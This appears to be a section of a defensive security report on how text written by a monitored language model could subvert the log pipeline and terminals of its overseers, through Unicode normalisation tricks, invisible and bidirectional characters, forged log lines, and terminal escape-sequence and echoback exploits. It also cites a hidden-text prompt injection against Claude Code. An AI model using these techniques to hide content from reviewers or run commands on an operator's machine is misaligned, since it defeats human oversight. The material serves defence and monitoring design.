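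Two surveys that examined applications directly produced very different results. ITPro's *Log4j* reports that two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode studied 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found the original Log4Shell flaw in 2.8% of them, or about 1,070. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that another security company, Contrast Security, found 12% of Java applications vulnerable in late 2024. Contrast may have counted later Log4j flaws too, and the two companies have different customers, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem grew.

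An operator can find out whether a particular monitor has a vulnerable version of Log4j by searching its machines for Log4j files and checking their versions. The search has to include copies packed inside other products, because Sonatype finds that many vulnerable copies arrive as part of another library, and developers who use that library may not know it contains Log4j.

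## Unicode decoding and normalisation

A filter that rejects `${` protects an old version of Log4j only if the text doesn't change between the filter and the logger. Unicode can represent what a reader would regard as the same character in several ways, and databases, search tools and web frameworks often convert these to a single form so that they can compare text. If this conversion happens after filtering, it can turn a harmless character into a metacharacter.

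### Code points and the four normalisation forms

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ and hexadecimal digits. The dollar sign is U+0024.

Some characters can be written as more than one sequence of code points. The letter é can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e (U+0065) followed by U+0301, a combining accent that attaches to the character before it. The two look identical, but a program that compares bytes treats them as different. *Normalisation* converts such sequences to a standard one.

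*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) describes the four standard forms. NFD splits each character into a base letter and its marks and puts the marks in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then recombines them where possible. Both keep differences in appearance that might matter. NFKD and NFKC also replace compatibility variants, such as superscripts, ligatures and the full-width letters that match the width of Chinese and Japanese characters.

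According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, only three characters come out differently in all four forms. One is ẛ (U+1E9B), a long s with a dot above it:

| Form | Result | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | long s with dot, as one character | U+1E9B | 3 |
| NFD | long s, then a combining dot | U+017F U+0307 | 4 |
| NFKC | ordinary s with dot, as one character | U+1E61 | 3 |
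| NFKD | ordinary s, then a combining dot | U+0073 U+0307 | 3 |

Whistler warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly to arbitrary text, because they erase distinctions that may carry meaning. A logger that applied NFKC to all text would record 2⁵ as 25.

None of the Unicode normalisation forms changes text that contains only ASCII characters, so normalisation doesn't remove ESC. It also leaves the 8-bit control codes that some terminals accept.

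### Filtering before normalising

The full-width dollar sign ＄ (U+FF04) is a compatibility variant of the ordinary one. Suppose the backup company's application deletes every `$` from a message and applies NFKC to make the log easier to search. The order of the two steps decides whether the filter works:

| Order | Original text | After one step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then NFKC | `＄{java:version}` | `＄{java:version}` | `${java:version}` |
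| NFKC, then filter | `＄{java:version}` | `${java:version}` | `{java:version}` |

If the filter runs before normalisation, a vulnerable Log4j later in the pipeline would replace the expression with the server's Java version. Normalising first fixes this and also lets the filter catch the small dollar sign ﹩ (U+FE69), which the programmer may not know about. A later program that applies NFKC again can't bring the dollar sign back, because normalising to NFKC a second time doesn't change the text.

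Using NFC instead would avoid this problem, since NFC leaves full-width characters unchanged. It still isn't completely safe, because all four normalisation forms convert the Greek question mark (U+037E), which looks like a semicolon, into an ASCII semicolon.

Searchlight Cyber's *Abusing Windows, .NET quirks, and Unicode Normalization to exploit DNN (DotNetNuke)* (2025) describes the same ordering mistake in the file uploader of DNN, a content management system. The uploader removed folder names, replaced extra dots and removed illegal characters before it converted the filename to ASCII, which turned full-width dots and backslashes into ordinary ones. An attacker without a login could therefore submit a filename that became the address of a shared folder on another computer. When DNN checked whether that file already existed, Windows contacted the other computer and could send it a hash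 of the server's login details.

That attack, CVE-2025-52488, needed an outgoing connection, and other checks stopped the outsider from writing files. CIRCL's *CWE-176* lists a second flaw in the same uploader, CVE-2025-59547, from September 2025.

Normalising text before a security check works only if it performs the same conversion as the program that later uses the text. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-13676* describes a flaw in fast-uri, a JavaScript library that parses web addresses. The library was supposed to convert the host name to ASCII, but it called a function that didn't exist, hid the error and returned the original Unicode. An application that checked this name against a list of forbidden hosts found no match, and Node.js then converted the name and connected to the forbidden host. The advisory's example uses the ideographic full stop 。 (U+3002), which the rules for domain names treat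 as a dot. Running NFKC before the check wouldn't have helped, because NFKC doesn't convert this character to a dot.

Combining normalisation with other changes can also go wrong. Lecture slides from Aoyama Gakuin University describe a website where an attacker could take over the account of bigbird by registering the name ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ and requesting a password reset. The site's clean-up turned the superscripts into BIGBIRD, and only a second pass produced bigbird, presumably because the site converted capitals to lowercase before it replaced the superscripts. Programmers can test for this by running their clean-up twice and checking that the second pass changes nothing.

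Some programs fail because they don't normalise at all. GCVE's *Improper Handling of Unicode Encoding* reports that the Python packaging tool setuptools compared file names with its exclusion rules byte by byte, so on a Mac it could publish a file whose name the developer had excluded in a different Unicode form. Vulners' *CVE-2026-49401 Deno Permission Bypass via Unicode Normalization Mismatch on macOS (APFS)* reports that a similar mismatch in Deno, a program for running JavaScript, let code bypass its file restrictions before version 2.7.14.

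Attackers use such flaws. NVD's *CVE-2024-43093* (2024) describes an Android filter that should have hidden sensitive folders but failed because of incorrect normalisation. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-43093* says the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw among those with confirmed attacks, although an attacker needed local access and some action by the user.

CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links 95 vulnerabilities to checking text before converting it to a standard form. Not all involve Unicode. The newest, from November 2026, is in MongoDB's driver for Node.js, where special characters in a host name could redirect a client's database traffic.

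### Text that grows

The Arabic character ﷺ (U+FDFA) is a whole phrase of blessing in one code point. NFKC and NFKD replace it with the phrase written out, which has 15 letters and 3 spaces, or 18 code points. In UTF-8 the original takes 3 bytes. Each Arabic letter takes 2 and each space takes 1, so the result takes

15 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 33 bytes,

which is 11 times as much. The Unicode Consortium gives this as the worst case for UTF-8. NFC at most triples the length of a text.

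Suppose a program accepts messages of up to 1,000 bytes and checks the length before applying NFKC. A message of 333 three-byte characters that each expand to 33 bytes passes the check at 999 bytes, then grows to 10,989. If the program is written in C and reserved 1,000 bytes for the result, it may write the rest over neighbouring memory. This usually crashes the program, and in the worst case it lets an attacker run code.

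Python and Java enlarge the string automatically, so problems appear later. A database may reject the record as too long, or a log collector may truncate it at its own limit. Truncating a JSON record removes its closing punctuation, so the next parser rejects it.

To prevent this, the program can reserve 11 bytes for every byte of input or check the length again after normalising. Python's normaliser has relied on a fixed limit. A developer quoted in a comment on Python's bug tracker mentions a limit of 20 code points for one character and a check that no character reaches 19, which U+FDFA only just passes (loewis, 2010).

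### Slow normalisation

Normalisation can also take too long. Every form has to put combining marks in a fixed order, with marks below a letter before marks above it, so that a letter with a dot above and a dot below has one spelling whichever dot was typed first.

Until 2026, Python sorted the marks by moving each one left past every mark that belonged after it. This is fast for the two or three marks in real words. But in a long run that alternates above, below, above, below, the first lower mark has to pass one upper mark, the second has to pass two, and so on. For k pairs of marks the total is

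1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 moves.

Putting ten combining marks in order during normalisation can take 15 moves, and a thousand marks can take 125,250. Half a megabyte of marks can take nearly 8 billion, which could occupy a processor for more than 30 seconds.

Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-3276] Potential DoS via quadratic complexity in unicodedata.normalize()*, announced this flaw as CVE-2026-3276 on 3 June. The patch, as packaged by SUSE, replaces the sort with one that takes time proportional to the length. MITRE's *CVE-2026-3276* (2026) gives the severity as 6.3 out of 10 and lists 3.14.6, 3.13.14 and 3.12.14 among the fixed versions. In November, Siemens added five industrial controller models to the record.

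A text-only model could not easily exploit this flaw in one ordinary message. Processing time grows with the square of the run's length, so a run of 20,000 bytes would take about a twentieth of a second on the same machine. Joining many messages before normalising them would not usually help either, because any letter or punctuation mark between them ends the run.

The web framework Django had two related problems on Windows, where Python's NFKC is slow. The first was in the code that redirects a browser to another address, and OSV's *CVE-2025-64458* (2025) rates it 7.5. The second, CVE-2026-25673, was in a form field for web addresses. Django normalised the whole address to check whether it began with something like `https:`, and the fix removed the normalisation.

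These flaws complicate the advice to normalise before filtering, because the normaliser then processes unchecked text. A length limit before normalisation keeps processing time short, and a second limit afterwards catches text that normalisation has made too long.

### Overlong UTF-8 and lone surrogates

In 2000, Microsoft's web server was vulnerable to overlong encodings because it checked web addresses for characters that could lead outside the public folders, and only then decoded overlong encodings of those characters. The Unicode Consortium responded in Unicode 3.1 by forbidding decoders to accept overlong encodings of common characters.

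Some decoders still accept overlong bytes. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records such a flaw from May 2026, CVE-2026-44288, in protobuf.js, a JavaScript library for a binary data format. A model's text shouldn't be able to trigger it, since the model's own decoder replaces overlong bytes.

Percent-encoding bypasses that protection. A web address can represent any byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so a model can write an overlong form in printable ASCII, such as the three-byte sequence `%E0%81%81` for the letter A. Removing the UTF-8 marker bits from those bytes leaves 0000 000001 000001, which is 65, the code for A. A correct decoder rejects the sequence, but according to GCVE, the address library uri-js accepted such sequences up to version 4.4.1 and could turn them into ASCII metacharacters. The same problem could arise if an application decodes Base64 from a model's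 answer and passes the bytes to a lenient decoder.

Lone surrogates come from UTF-16, an encoding that Windows, Java and JavaScript use internally. UTF-16 stores most characters as one 16-bit number, but an emoji such as 😀 needs two, called surrogates, from a range that Unicode reserves for this purpose. JSON can write this pair as `\ud83d\ude00`. Either half by itself is a lone surrogate, which represents no character and can't appear in valid UTF-8.

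Python's JSON parser accepts a lone surrogate written as an escape, which is how a model's text could have reached the LangGraph flaw. The error occurs when a program writes the string out as UTF-8. If Python's standard file logger does the writing with its default settings, it catches the error, prints a warning elsewhere and leaves the entry out of the file.

A JavaScript program that shortens a model's message to 100 UTF-16 code units may cut an emoji in half, leaving a lone surrogate. The Python program that receives the message then loses the whole log entry, even without an attacker. Replacing lone surrogates immediately after parsing prevents the loss, as does logging in JSON with Python's default settings, which write the surrogate back as a six-character ASCII escape.

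### Best-fit conversion on Windows

Before Unicode, Windows used code pages, small character sets for particular groups of languages. Windows still offers older functions that use code pages alongside newer ones that use Unicode. When an older function receives a character that its code page lacks, Windows often substitutes a similar-looking one, which Microsoft calls a best fit.

In *WorstFit*, Tsai and Splitline (2025) show the effect on an English-language system, where `√π⁷≤∞` becomes `vp7=8`. NFKC would change only the superscript 7, so normalising text beforehand doesn't make it safe for a program that uses these functions.

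The substitutions also depend on the computer's language settings. The yen sign becomes a backslash on a Japanese system and a Y on a Central European one, and most other code pages keep it. Even Raymond (2025), who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, predicted one substitution wrongly. He copied Ð to the clipboard and expected to read back D in an older code page, but got the code for É.

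Tsai and Splitline came across best-fit conversion while looking at PHP-CGI, a program that runs PHP web pages. In 2012, researchers had found that the part of a web address after the question mark could reach PHP-CGI as command-line options, which begin with a hyphen. PHP's developers fixed this by ignoring the options if that text began with a hyphen. Twelve years later, Tsai and Splitline tried a soft hyphen (U+00AD), an invisible character that marks where a word may break. The check let it through, and Windows' best-fit conversion then changed it to an ordinary hyphen.

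The flaw CVE-2024-4577 let outsiders use a web request to run code on Windows servers, but only those that ran PHP-CGI with a Chinese or Japanese code page.

Best-fit conversion can also undo escaping. Windows passes a new program its whole command line as one string, with quotation marks around any argument that contains spaces. Suppose an application passes on a model's title for a report, `weekly＂ ＂summary`, in which the inner marks are full-width. The application adds ordinary quotation marks around the title and has nothing inside it to escape. If the receiving program uses the older functions on an English-language system, it gets:

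```
"weekly" "summary"
```

The program now has two arguments instead of one. If the extra argument is an option, the text can change what the program does, and some programs have options that run other programs. The application's programming language makes no difference, because the program that receives the command line does the conversion.

Vendors disagreed about who should fix this. Of the 14 reports Tsai and Splitline list, four led to CVE numbers, one led to a fix without a CVE number, and five were refused. The developer of the download tool curl called the conversion a Windows feature. Microsoft argued in general that applications shouldn't put untrusted text on a command line. It initially rejected all three reports about its own programs, but accepted the one about Excel on the third attempt.

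NVD's *CVE-2025-71316*, published in June 2026, describes the same fault in sqldiff, a tool for comparing SQLite databases. The tool could mistake file names for options and load a library chosen by the attacker. The record gives a severity of 9.2 and dates the fix to around 26 December 2025.

Developers can avoid the problem by using the Unicode functions throughout. Windows also has a setting that makes the older functions use UTF-8, but Tsai and Splitline note that it was still in beta when they wrote.

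### What a model's text can reach

Most of these flaws can be exploited using only valid characters, which the model's decoder passes on unchanged. Full-width punctuation is common in Chinese and Japanese text, so models have probably been trained on many examples of it.

| Flaw | Can decoded model text trigger it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike becomes a metacharacter | yes | a consumer that normalises after filtering |
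| Text grows | yes | NFKC or NFKD after the last length check |
| Slow sorting of marks | only with very long output | an unpatched version of Python |
| Overlong UTF-8 as raw bytes | no | |
| Overlong UTF-8, percent-encoded | yes | a lenient decoder further along |
| Lone surrogate | only as an escape such as `\ud83d` | a JSON parser that accepts it |
| Best-fit conversion | yes | a Windows program that uses the older functions |

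CVE-2024-4577 is harder to exploit with model output than it may appear from the last row, because an application would have to put the model's text into a web request to a vulnerable server. Applications more commonly pass a title or file name to a command-line tool.

### Text that people and programs read differently

The text a person sees when checking a log can also differ from the text a program processes. In the examples below, angle brackets stand for a single invisible character.

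Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and Unicode has characters that force a direction where the automatic rules fail. U+202E makes everything after it run from right to left until U+202C ends the effect. A model could write:

```
Errors: ⟨U+202E⟩12⟨U+202C⟩
```

Unicode direction characters can make a web page that follows the Unicode rules show the number 12 as 21, while a program still reads it as 12. Many terminals ignore these characters, so two operators looking at the same record in different viewers may see different numbers.

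Programmers know direction characters mainly as a way to disguise source code. UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey* reports that GitHub, GitLab and most modern editors now warn about these characters in code. A log viewer may give no such warning. UnicodeFYI also cites a Unicode report's recommendation that editors make the characters visible. The advice still seems sensible for logs, although the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* states that nobody has maintained that report since 2014 and that parts of it may conflict with newer standards.

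Other characters are invisible. The zero-width space (U+200B), for example, marks a place where a line may break. If a model writes `er⟨U+200B⟩ror`, a person reads *error*, but a search for that word misses the record.

Tag characters can hide a whole message. Each copies a printable ASCII character, with hexadecimal E0000 added to its code point, so O (U+004F) becomes U+E004F. They are mainly used in a few flag emoji, such as Scotland's. Elsewhere, most viewers don't display them, but a program that reads the text still receives them. The hidden text may influence another language model that reviews the log, though the models in *Reverse CAPTCHA* rarely followed hidden instructions when they had no tools.

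None of the four normalisation forms removes direction characters, zero-width spaces or tag characters, so an application has to deal with them separately. Deleting them all would corrupt some text, because some emoji and several scripts, including Persian, need invisible characters to display correctly. A log viewer can show the code point in place of the character, as the examples here do.

The line separator U+2028, which can break a JSON record in two, can also forge a record in a plain-text log, even if the logger escapes newlines. Python's `splitlines()` splits the text there, but the search tool grep doesn't. Suppose the log contains:

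```
02:14 INFO Backup finished⟨U+2028⟩02:15 INFO Restore test passed
```

An operator who searches with grep gets one record with odd text at the end, but a Python script that uses `splitlines()` to count successful restore tests gets two records and counts a test that never happened.

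## Terminal escape sequences in log viewers

Unlike invisible Unicode characters, which can mislead an operator, escape sequences can control the program that displays the log. If the operator opens a log with `cat` or `tail`, the terminal receives any escape sequences in the output and may respond by recolouring text, renaming its window or replacing the contents of the clipboard. In terminals with certain flaws, displaying such text has also run commands on the operator's computer.

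### How a terminal reads text

A modern terminal is a program that imitates a hardware device, usually the VT100 or a later model from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The device was a screen and keyboard cabled to a shared computer, which sent text and display commands over the same cable. Terminal programs still receive both in one stream. They draw ordinary characters at the cursor and treat a few control characters as complete commands. Carriage return, for example, moves the cursor to the start of the line, and backspace moves it one place left.

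ESC tells the terminal that a command follows. The next character usually selects one of three families:

| Family | Begins with | Ends with | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, Control Sequence Introducer | `⟨ESC⟩[` | usually a letter | colours, moving the cursor, clearing the screen |
| OSC, Operating System Command | `⟨ESC⟩]` | `⟨ESC⟩\` or code 7 | window title, clipboard, links |
| DCS, Device Control String | `⟨ESC⟩P` | `⟨ESC⟩\` | graphics, questions about settings |

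According to *Terminal Compatibility*, part of the manual for the fish command shell, a terminal must ignore any valid sequence it doesn't support. The same log can therefore be harmless in one terminal and change the window title in another.

Suppose the model writes `Backup ⟨ESC⟩[32mfinished⟨ESC⟩[0m`. After drawing the first word, the terminal reads the rest as follows:

| Characters | What the terminal does |
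|---|---|
| `⟨ESC⟩` | stops drawing and waits for a command |
| `[` | selects the CSI family |
| `32` | stores the number, which stands for green text |
| `m` | ends the sequence and applies the number as a text style |
| `finished` | draws the word in green |
| `⟨ESC⟩[0m` | returns to the normal style |

The operator sees *Backup finished* with the second word in green. The nine characters of the two sequences don't appear.

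### Text that hides or overwrites other text

David Leadbeater, a security researcher, audited terminal programs in 2022 and 2023 and sorted the problems into classes in a write-up on his website, dgl.cx. In the simplest class, the text uses only terminal features that work as designed.

Some of these tricks don't need ESC. If a message contains `draft`, five backspaces and `final`, the terminal draws the second word over the first. The reader sees only `final`, but a search of the file still finds `draft`. A sequence can also switch the terminal to line-drawing symbols, which turns the text that follows into gibberish until the reader resets the terminal.

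Trail of Bits used colour to hide text in its April 2025 tests of Claude Code. The researchers built a tool that returned a dull description of the user's computers, with one sentence in white saying that Python downloads had to come from a particular server. The user saw a gap on a white background, but the model read the sentence and recommended that server when the user asked a programming question. The sentence would have been easy to see on a dark background, but some terminals have an "invisible" text style that hides text on any background.

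Trail of Bits also describes how text can move the cursor up and print over earlier lines, or clear the screen and add blank lines so that the jump looks like normal scrolling. Text can also show one web address but link to another. The tests covered text from a tool, but a terminal treats text from a model the same way. It is unclear whether later versions of Claude Code filter these sequences.

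Terminal escape sequences are most dangerous when someone makes a decision based on the display. OpenClaw, an AI agent, asks its user to approve certain actions. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 &lt; 2026.3.25* reports that a malicious tool could put escape sequences in its title to change what the user saw in the approval prompt. The sequences could also reach the permission log and mislead someone checking the decision later. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.24.

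Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language, had a similar flaw until version 2.5.2. According to GCVE, Hex printed package descriptions and search results without escaping them. Anyone who published a package could change the web address or installation command that a developer saw, or put text on the developer's clipboard. The record, from October 2026, is the newest of 156 in GCVE's database for this kind of weakness.

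### Logs that reached the terminal unescaped

The program that writes the log can prevent all of this by escaping control characters, but many programs don't. The flaw in tracing-subscriber, the Rust logging library mentioned earlier, is a typical case (CVE-2025-58160). OSV's *RUSTSEC-2025-0055* (2025) calls the impact minimal in isolation, but warns that attackers could use the flaw to exploit vulnerabilities in a terminal. That seems fair, since the library only passes the text along and its effect depends on the terminal.

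The corrected code on Searchfox replaces ESC with the four printable characters `\x1b`. It also escapes bell, backspace, form feed, delete and the control characters with codes 128 to 159. It doesn't escape carriage return or newline, so `draft` followed by a carriage return and `final` could still appear as just `final`. Debian's *CVE-2025-58160* lists the library as fixed in development versions but still vulnerable in the bookworm and trixie releases, because Debian considers the issue minor.

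Dangerzone is closer to the case of a monitored model. It converts suspicious documents to safe PDFs inside a container, a sandbox meant to isolate them from the rest of the computer. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-39342 Detail* (2023), the command-line version copied the container's log to the user's terminal. A document that took over the container could therefore send escape sequences through the log to change the window title or imitate Dangerzone's messages. The names of files being converted could also carry these sequences, even if the container had not been compromised. Version 0.4.2 fixed the flaw, which affected few people because most use the graphical version.

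The attack would have worked even if the container had no other flaw, because Dangerzone itself carried the log out of it. Kubernetes, which manages containers on large groups of servers, had the same weakness in its command-line tool, kubectl (CVE-2021-25743). Leadbeater found that a program inside a container could exploit it by writing a message to the file that records why the program stopped. The Kubernetes developers didn't consider the flaw serious and left it unfixed for some time, so he wrote the fix himself.

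### Replies that the terminal types into a shell

Terminals also reply to some escape sequences. The sequence `⟨ESC⟩[6n` requests the cursor position, and the terminal might reply with `⟨ESC⟩[12;40R`, meaning row 12, column 40. Text editors use such queries to lay out the screen.

The terminal sends its reply to a query through the channel that carries keystrokes, and the receiving program can't reliably distinguish the two. An editor that sent the query reads the reply. But if the query was in a log that the operator displayed with `cat`, no program is waiting for the reply. After `cat` finishes, the shell, which runs the operator's commands, reads the reply as if the operator had typed it. A reply that gives the cursor position leaves at most a few stray characters on the command line.

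The danger comes from queries whose answers contain text that the sender chose. Leadbeater calls this an *echoback* and credits HD Moore with the first known account, from 2003. Moore's example worked like this:

1. The displayed text set the window title to a shell command.
2. It then asked the terminal to report the title.
3. The terminal sent the title back as keystrokes.
4. The shell put the command on its command line, in invisible text, next to a request to press Enter.

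Moore imagined an administrator watching a web server's log with `tail`, which is much like an operator reading a model's output.

The sender never receives the terminal's answer but doesn't need it, because the command is already in the log and the terminal and shell are both on the reader's side. A one-way link between the model and the monitor would therefore not stop the attack. The command runs on the machine where the shell is running. If the operator has logged in to the log server through SSH, a program for controlling another computer, SSH forwards the answer to the server and the command runs there.

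Most terminals stopped reporting titles by default after 2003. But almost twenty years later, Leadbeater found the feature enabled in WezTerm, SwiftTerm and ConEmu, and Moore's original text worked unchanged in WezTerm. The problem reappeared in Ghostty 1.0.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-56803 Detail*.

How much an echoback can do depends on whether the answer can include control characters. If it can't, the command waits on the command line until the reader presses Enter. If it can, the answer may include its own newline, and the command runs as soon as the text is displayed. The table lists several of the flaws from the audit:

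| Terminal and CVE | What the terminal repeated | Control characters in the answer | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEmu, CVE-2022-46387 and CVE-2023-39150 | window title | yes | second fix stops commands from running without Enter |
| iTerm2, CVE-2022-45872 | invalid question about a setting | yes, but only at the end of a sequence | 3.4.18 |
| mintty, CVE-2022-47583 | invalid question about a setting | yes | 3.6.3 |
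| mintty, CVE-2023-39726 | font name | yes | 3.6.5 |
| xterm, CVE-2022-45063 | font name | only a final code 7 | patch 375 |

DEC's terminals let a program request a current setting with a sequence called DECRQSS. Leadbeater tested a real DEC terminal, a VT520, and found that it never repeated any of the sender's text when the request was invalid. xterm's documentation, which other developers used as a reference, described different behaviour. Researchers reported the resulting flaw in xterm in 2008, but the documentation stayed wrong until 2023, and several newer terminals copied the mistake.

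xterm's font flaw shows that blocking newlines may not be enough. The answer could end only with code 7, which normally sounds a bell. But in the shell Zsh, when it uses the key bindings of the editor vi, code 7 means "list the possible expansions of this text", and expanding text can run a command within it. A reader with that configuration didn't have to press anything.

The fix for ConEmu's first flaw failed for a similar reason. The developer blocked some control characters but missed Ctrl-O, which some command lines treat much like Enter. Leadbeater offered a patch that disabled title reports, but the developer kept the feature.

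The audit produced 10 CVEs in terminal emulators. The write-up's closing list has 12 because it also includes one in the text viewer `less` and one in the console of the OpenBSD operating system.

### Four repairs to kitty in 2026

Newer flaws in kitty, a popular terminal for Linux and macOS, suggest that the problem persists. The stack.watch page *Kitty Kovidgoyal Kitty* lists 13 vulnerabilities in 2026, up from one in 2025. Some don't involve displayed text, but at least four allowed displayed text to run code.

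The most direct vulnerability was in the kitty terminal emulator. OSV's *CVE-2026-42851* (2026) states that displayed text could make kitty run Python code inside its own process without asking the user, and gives a log line as one example of how the text might arrive. Version 0.47.0 fixed the vulnerability.

The other three were echobacks, and the repairs came one after another:

- **0.47.3:** kitty's answer to a question about colours included text from the question, newlines and all. Red Hat's *Bug 2488553 (CVE-2026-54057)* (2026) records the flaw. The fix limited the repeated text to printable ASCII.
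- **0.48.2:** one kitty feature could type printable characters into the shell, and another, meant for SSH connections, could type a newline. Red Hat's *Bug 2513692 (CVE-2026-72913)* (2026) explains that displayed text could trigger them in turn and so complete a command.
- **0.49.0:** the colour answer still accepted enough printable characters to spell a command, and the SSH feature still supplied a newline. stack.watch gives this flaw, CVE-2026-95832, a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

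Limiting the answer to printable characters failed because shell commands are printable. The limit removed only the newline, which another part of the same program could supply. A logger that escaped ESC and its 8-bit equivalents would have stopped all three echobacks, because each needed an escape sequence in the displayed text to trigger the answer.

### iTerm2 and the file that had to be there

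An echoback is also possible when the sender has very little control over the answer. OpenAI's programming agent Codex found an example in iTerm2, a terminal for macOS. *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-41253, which allowed a displayed text file to start a program.

iTerm2 has a feature that helps people work on remote computers. After connecting through SSH, it starts a small script called the conductor on the remote machine, and the two exchange messages as escape sequences. iTerm2 didn't check that these messages came from a real conductor. Displaying the file had this effect:

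1. A DCS sequence in the file announced that a conductor had started.
2. iTerm2 asked the supposed conductor which shell and which version of Python the remote machine had. It always asks the same questions, so the file already contained the replies, as OSC sequences.
3. iTerm2 then prepared a command for the conductor, including a value taken from the false announcement. It encoded the command in Base64 and sent it off in several pieces.
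4. In a real session, SSH would have carried the pieces to the remote machine. Here there was no SSH connection, so the reader's own shell received them and tried to run each one as a command.

The Base64 encoding limited the sender to letters, digits, plus signs and slashes, with equals signs as padding, so the text couldn't include the spaces that separate a command from its arguments. Most of the pieces were nonsense that the shell rejected. But a shell treats a word containing a slash as the path to a program, relative to the current folder, and `bin/hello` is made entirely of Base64 characters. Nguyen chose the value in the announcement so that the last piece spelled such a path.

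The attack therefore needed an executable file at exactly that location, and the reader had to run `cat` from the folder that contained it. In the demonstration, both files came in one zip archive. A text-only model could write the sequences but couldn't create the program, so someone else would have to put it there. Reading logs from a folder where outsiders can't create files would have prevented this attack.

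Leadbeater had already demonstrated the same idea with replies that terminals send in normal operation. If text contains a query for a colour's value, some terminals reply with something like `rgb:ffff/0000/0000`, which a shell can also interpret as a file path. Fixing the echoback flaws does not remove these replies, because legitimate programs rely on them.

The researchers reported the iTerm2 flaw on 30 March 2026, and a fix appeared in the public source code the next day. NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail* (2026) lists versions up to 3.6.9 as affected. VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution* identifies 3.6.10, built on 20 April, as the first stable release with the fix. The patch was public for the three weeks before that release, and Nguyen's team rebuilt a working exploit from it alone. By October, iTerm2 had reached version 3.7.4.

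### Memory errors, unsafe quoting and leaks

Terminals can also fail while reading a sequence. Many are written in C or similar languages, so text too long for its reserved space can overwrite neighbouring memory. Until version 0.49.0, kitty reserved room for four code points when it read a certain sequence for resizing text. Some visible characters, including many family emoji, consist of more than four. stack.watch reports that such a character could crash kitty, closing all its windows and ending the programs running in them.

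Leadbeater found more serious errors in OpenBSD's console, the text screen built into the operating system. Since this code runs in the kernel, a short sequence could crash the machine. Triggering a later flaw in the same console took about two gigabytes of semicolons, far more than a model could put in an ordinary message. An operator who read the log from another computer would not have triggered either flaw, because the text would have gone to that computer's terminal.

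A terminal may also handle a sequence correctly and then pass its contents on unsafely. Windows Terminal let text set the current folder so that a new tab could open there. It put the folder's name between quotation marks in a command but didn't escape quotation marks inside the name. A folder name containing quotation marks could therefore add another command, which ran when the reader duplicated the tab (CVE-2022-44702). The terminal rxvt-unicode made the same mistake as vLLM's tool-call parser by passing text to an `eval` function, in this case Perl's. That flaw (CVE-2022-4170) affected only users with certain background settings, such as a transparent window.

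The last of Leadbeater's classes covers leaks. Apple's Terminal accepts an escape sequence that gives the current folder as an address, which may include a computer's name. Terminal looks the name up in DNS to check whether it refers to the reader's own machine. As with Log4j, the query can reach a DNS server that the sender controls. Leadbeater points out that someone could plant such a name in a log to find out whether anyone reads it, or use it to carry data out of a system that has no internet connection. The operator's laptop makes the query, so this works even if the logs leave that system over a one-way link.

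Other leaks matter less for a text-only model. Some terminals let a program read the clipboard or find out which characters are on the screen, but they send that information as keystrokes to whatever program is running in the window. A model on the far side of a one-way link can't read it, though an attacker who had broken into a server could read it if an administrator was logged in to that server.

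### Showing, escaping or removing control characters

The oldest defence is *caret notation*, which shows a control character as a caret followed by the character whose code is 64 higher. ESC has code 27 and `[` has code 91, so ESC appears as `^[`. The command `cat -v` uses this notation.

The table shows what a reader would see if each method were applied to the green backup message.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
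|---|---|---|
| Caret notation, with `cat -v` | `Backup ^[[32mfinished^[[0m` | makes accented and non-Latin text unreadable |
| `less` with its normal settings | `Backup ESC[32mfinishedESC[0m` | still obeys backspaces |
| Remove ESC | `Backup [32mfinished[0m` | hides the fact that there was an ESC |
| Remove whole sequences | `Backup finished` | must find the end of each sequence exactly as the terminal would |

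`cat -v` also writes é as `M-CM-)`, because it converts each non-ASCII byte separately. This is a serious drawback for French logs and makes Japanese logs useless. The output is also ambiguous, because `cat -v` shows an escape character as `^[`, which a model can also write as ordinary text.

`less` is easier to read because it leaves accented letters unchanged and highlights the word ESC. However, many programs start it with the option `-R`, which lets colours through. Git does this by default when it displays a project's history. `less` must then filter out unsafe sequences, and CVE-2022-46663 was a flaw in that filter. Leadbeater found that `less` and most terminals used different rules for where a link ended, so `less` treated the text that followed as part of a harmless link, while the terminal treated it as a new command. Combined with the DECRQSS flaw in mintty, the default terminal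 of Git for Windows, this meant that running `git log` in a malicious project could start a program chosen by an attacker.

This is another parser differential, and a good reason not to remove or allow whole sequences by pattern. A filter that escapes each ESC doesn't have to detect where a sequence ends, because without ESC the terminal draws the remaining characters as text. Escaping is also better than deletion for a monitor, since it keeps evidence that the model wrote a control character.

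Leadbeater considers it safest to print only printable characters, plus newlines where the text needs them. He calls escaping only ESC a good compromise that protects against most attacks on the terminal but not against confusing text, because backspaces still work.

Running the viewer inside another terminal program gives less protection than it appears to. `screen` and `tmux`, which keep sessions open after the user disconnects, interpret escape sequences themselves, but both have a sequence that passes text through to the outer terminal. `tmux` has disabled this by default since version 3.3. Mosh, an alternative to SSH, isolates the reader's terminal more thoroughly. It works out on the server what the screen should look like and sends only the changes, so the original sequences never reach it.

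### Sequences without ESC

Trail of Bits recommends replacing every byte with the hexadecimal value 1B, on the grounds that all escape sequences recognised by modern terminals start with it. This is true of many terminals but not all. The standards also define a single control character for each family, with a code 64 higher than that of the character that normally follows ESC:

| Family | Usual form | Single character | Bytes in UTF-8 |
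|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | `⟨ESC⟩[` | U+009B | C2 9B |
| OSC | `⟨ESC⟩]` | U+009D | C2 9D |
| DCS | `⟨ESC⟩P` | U+0090 | C2 90 |

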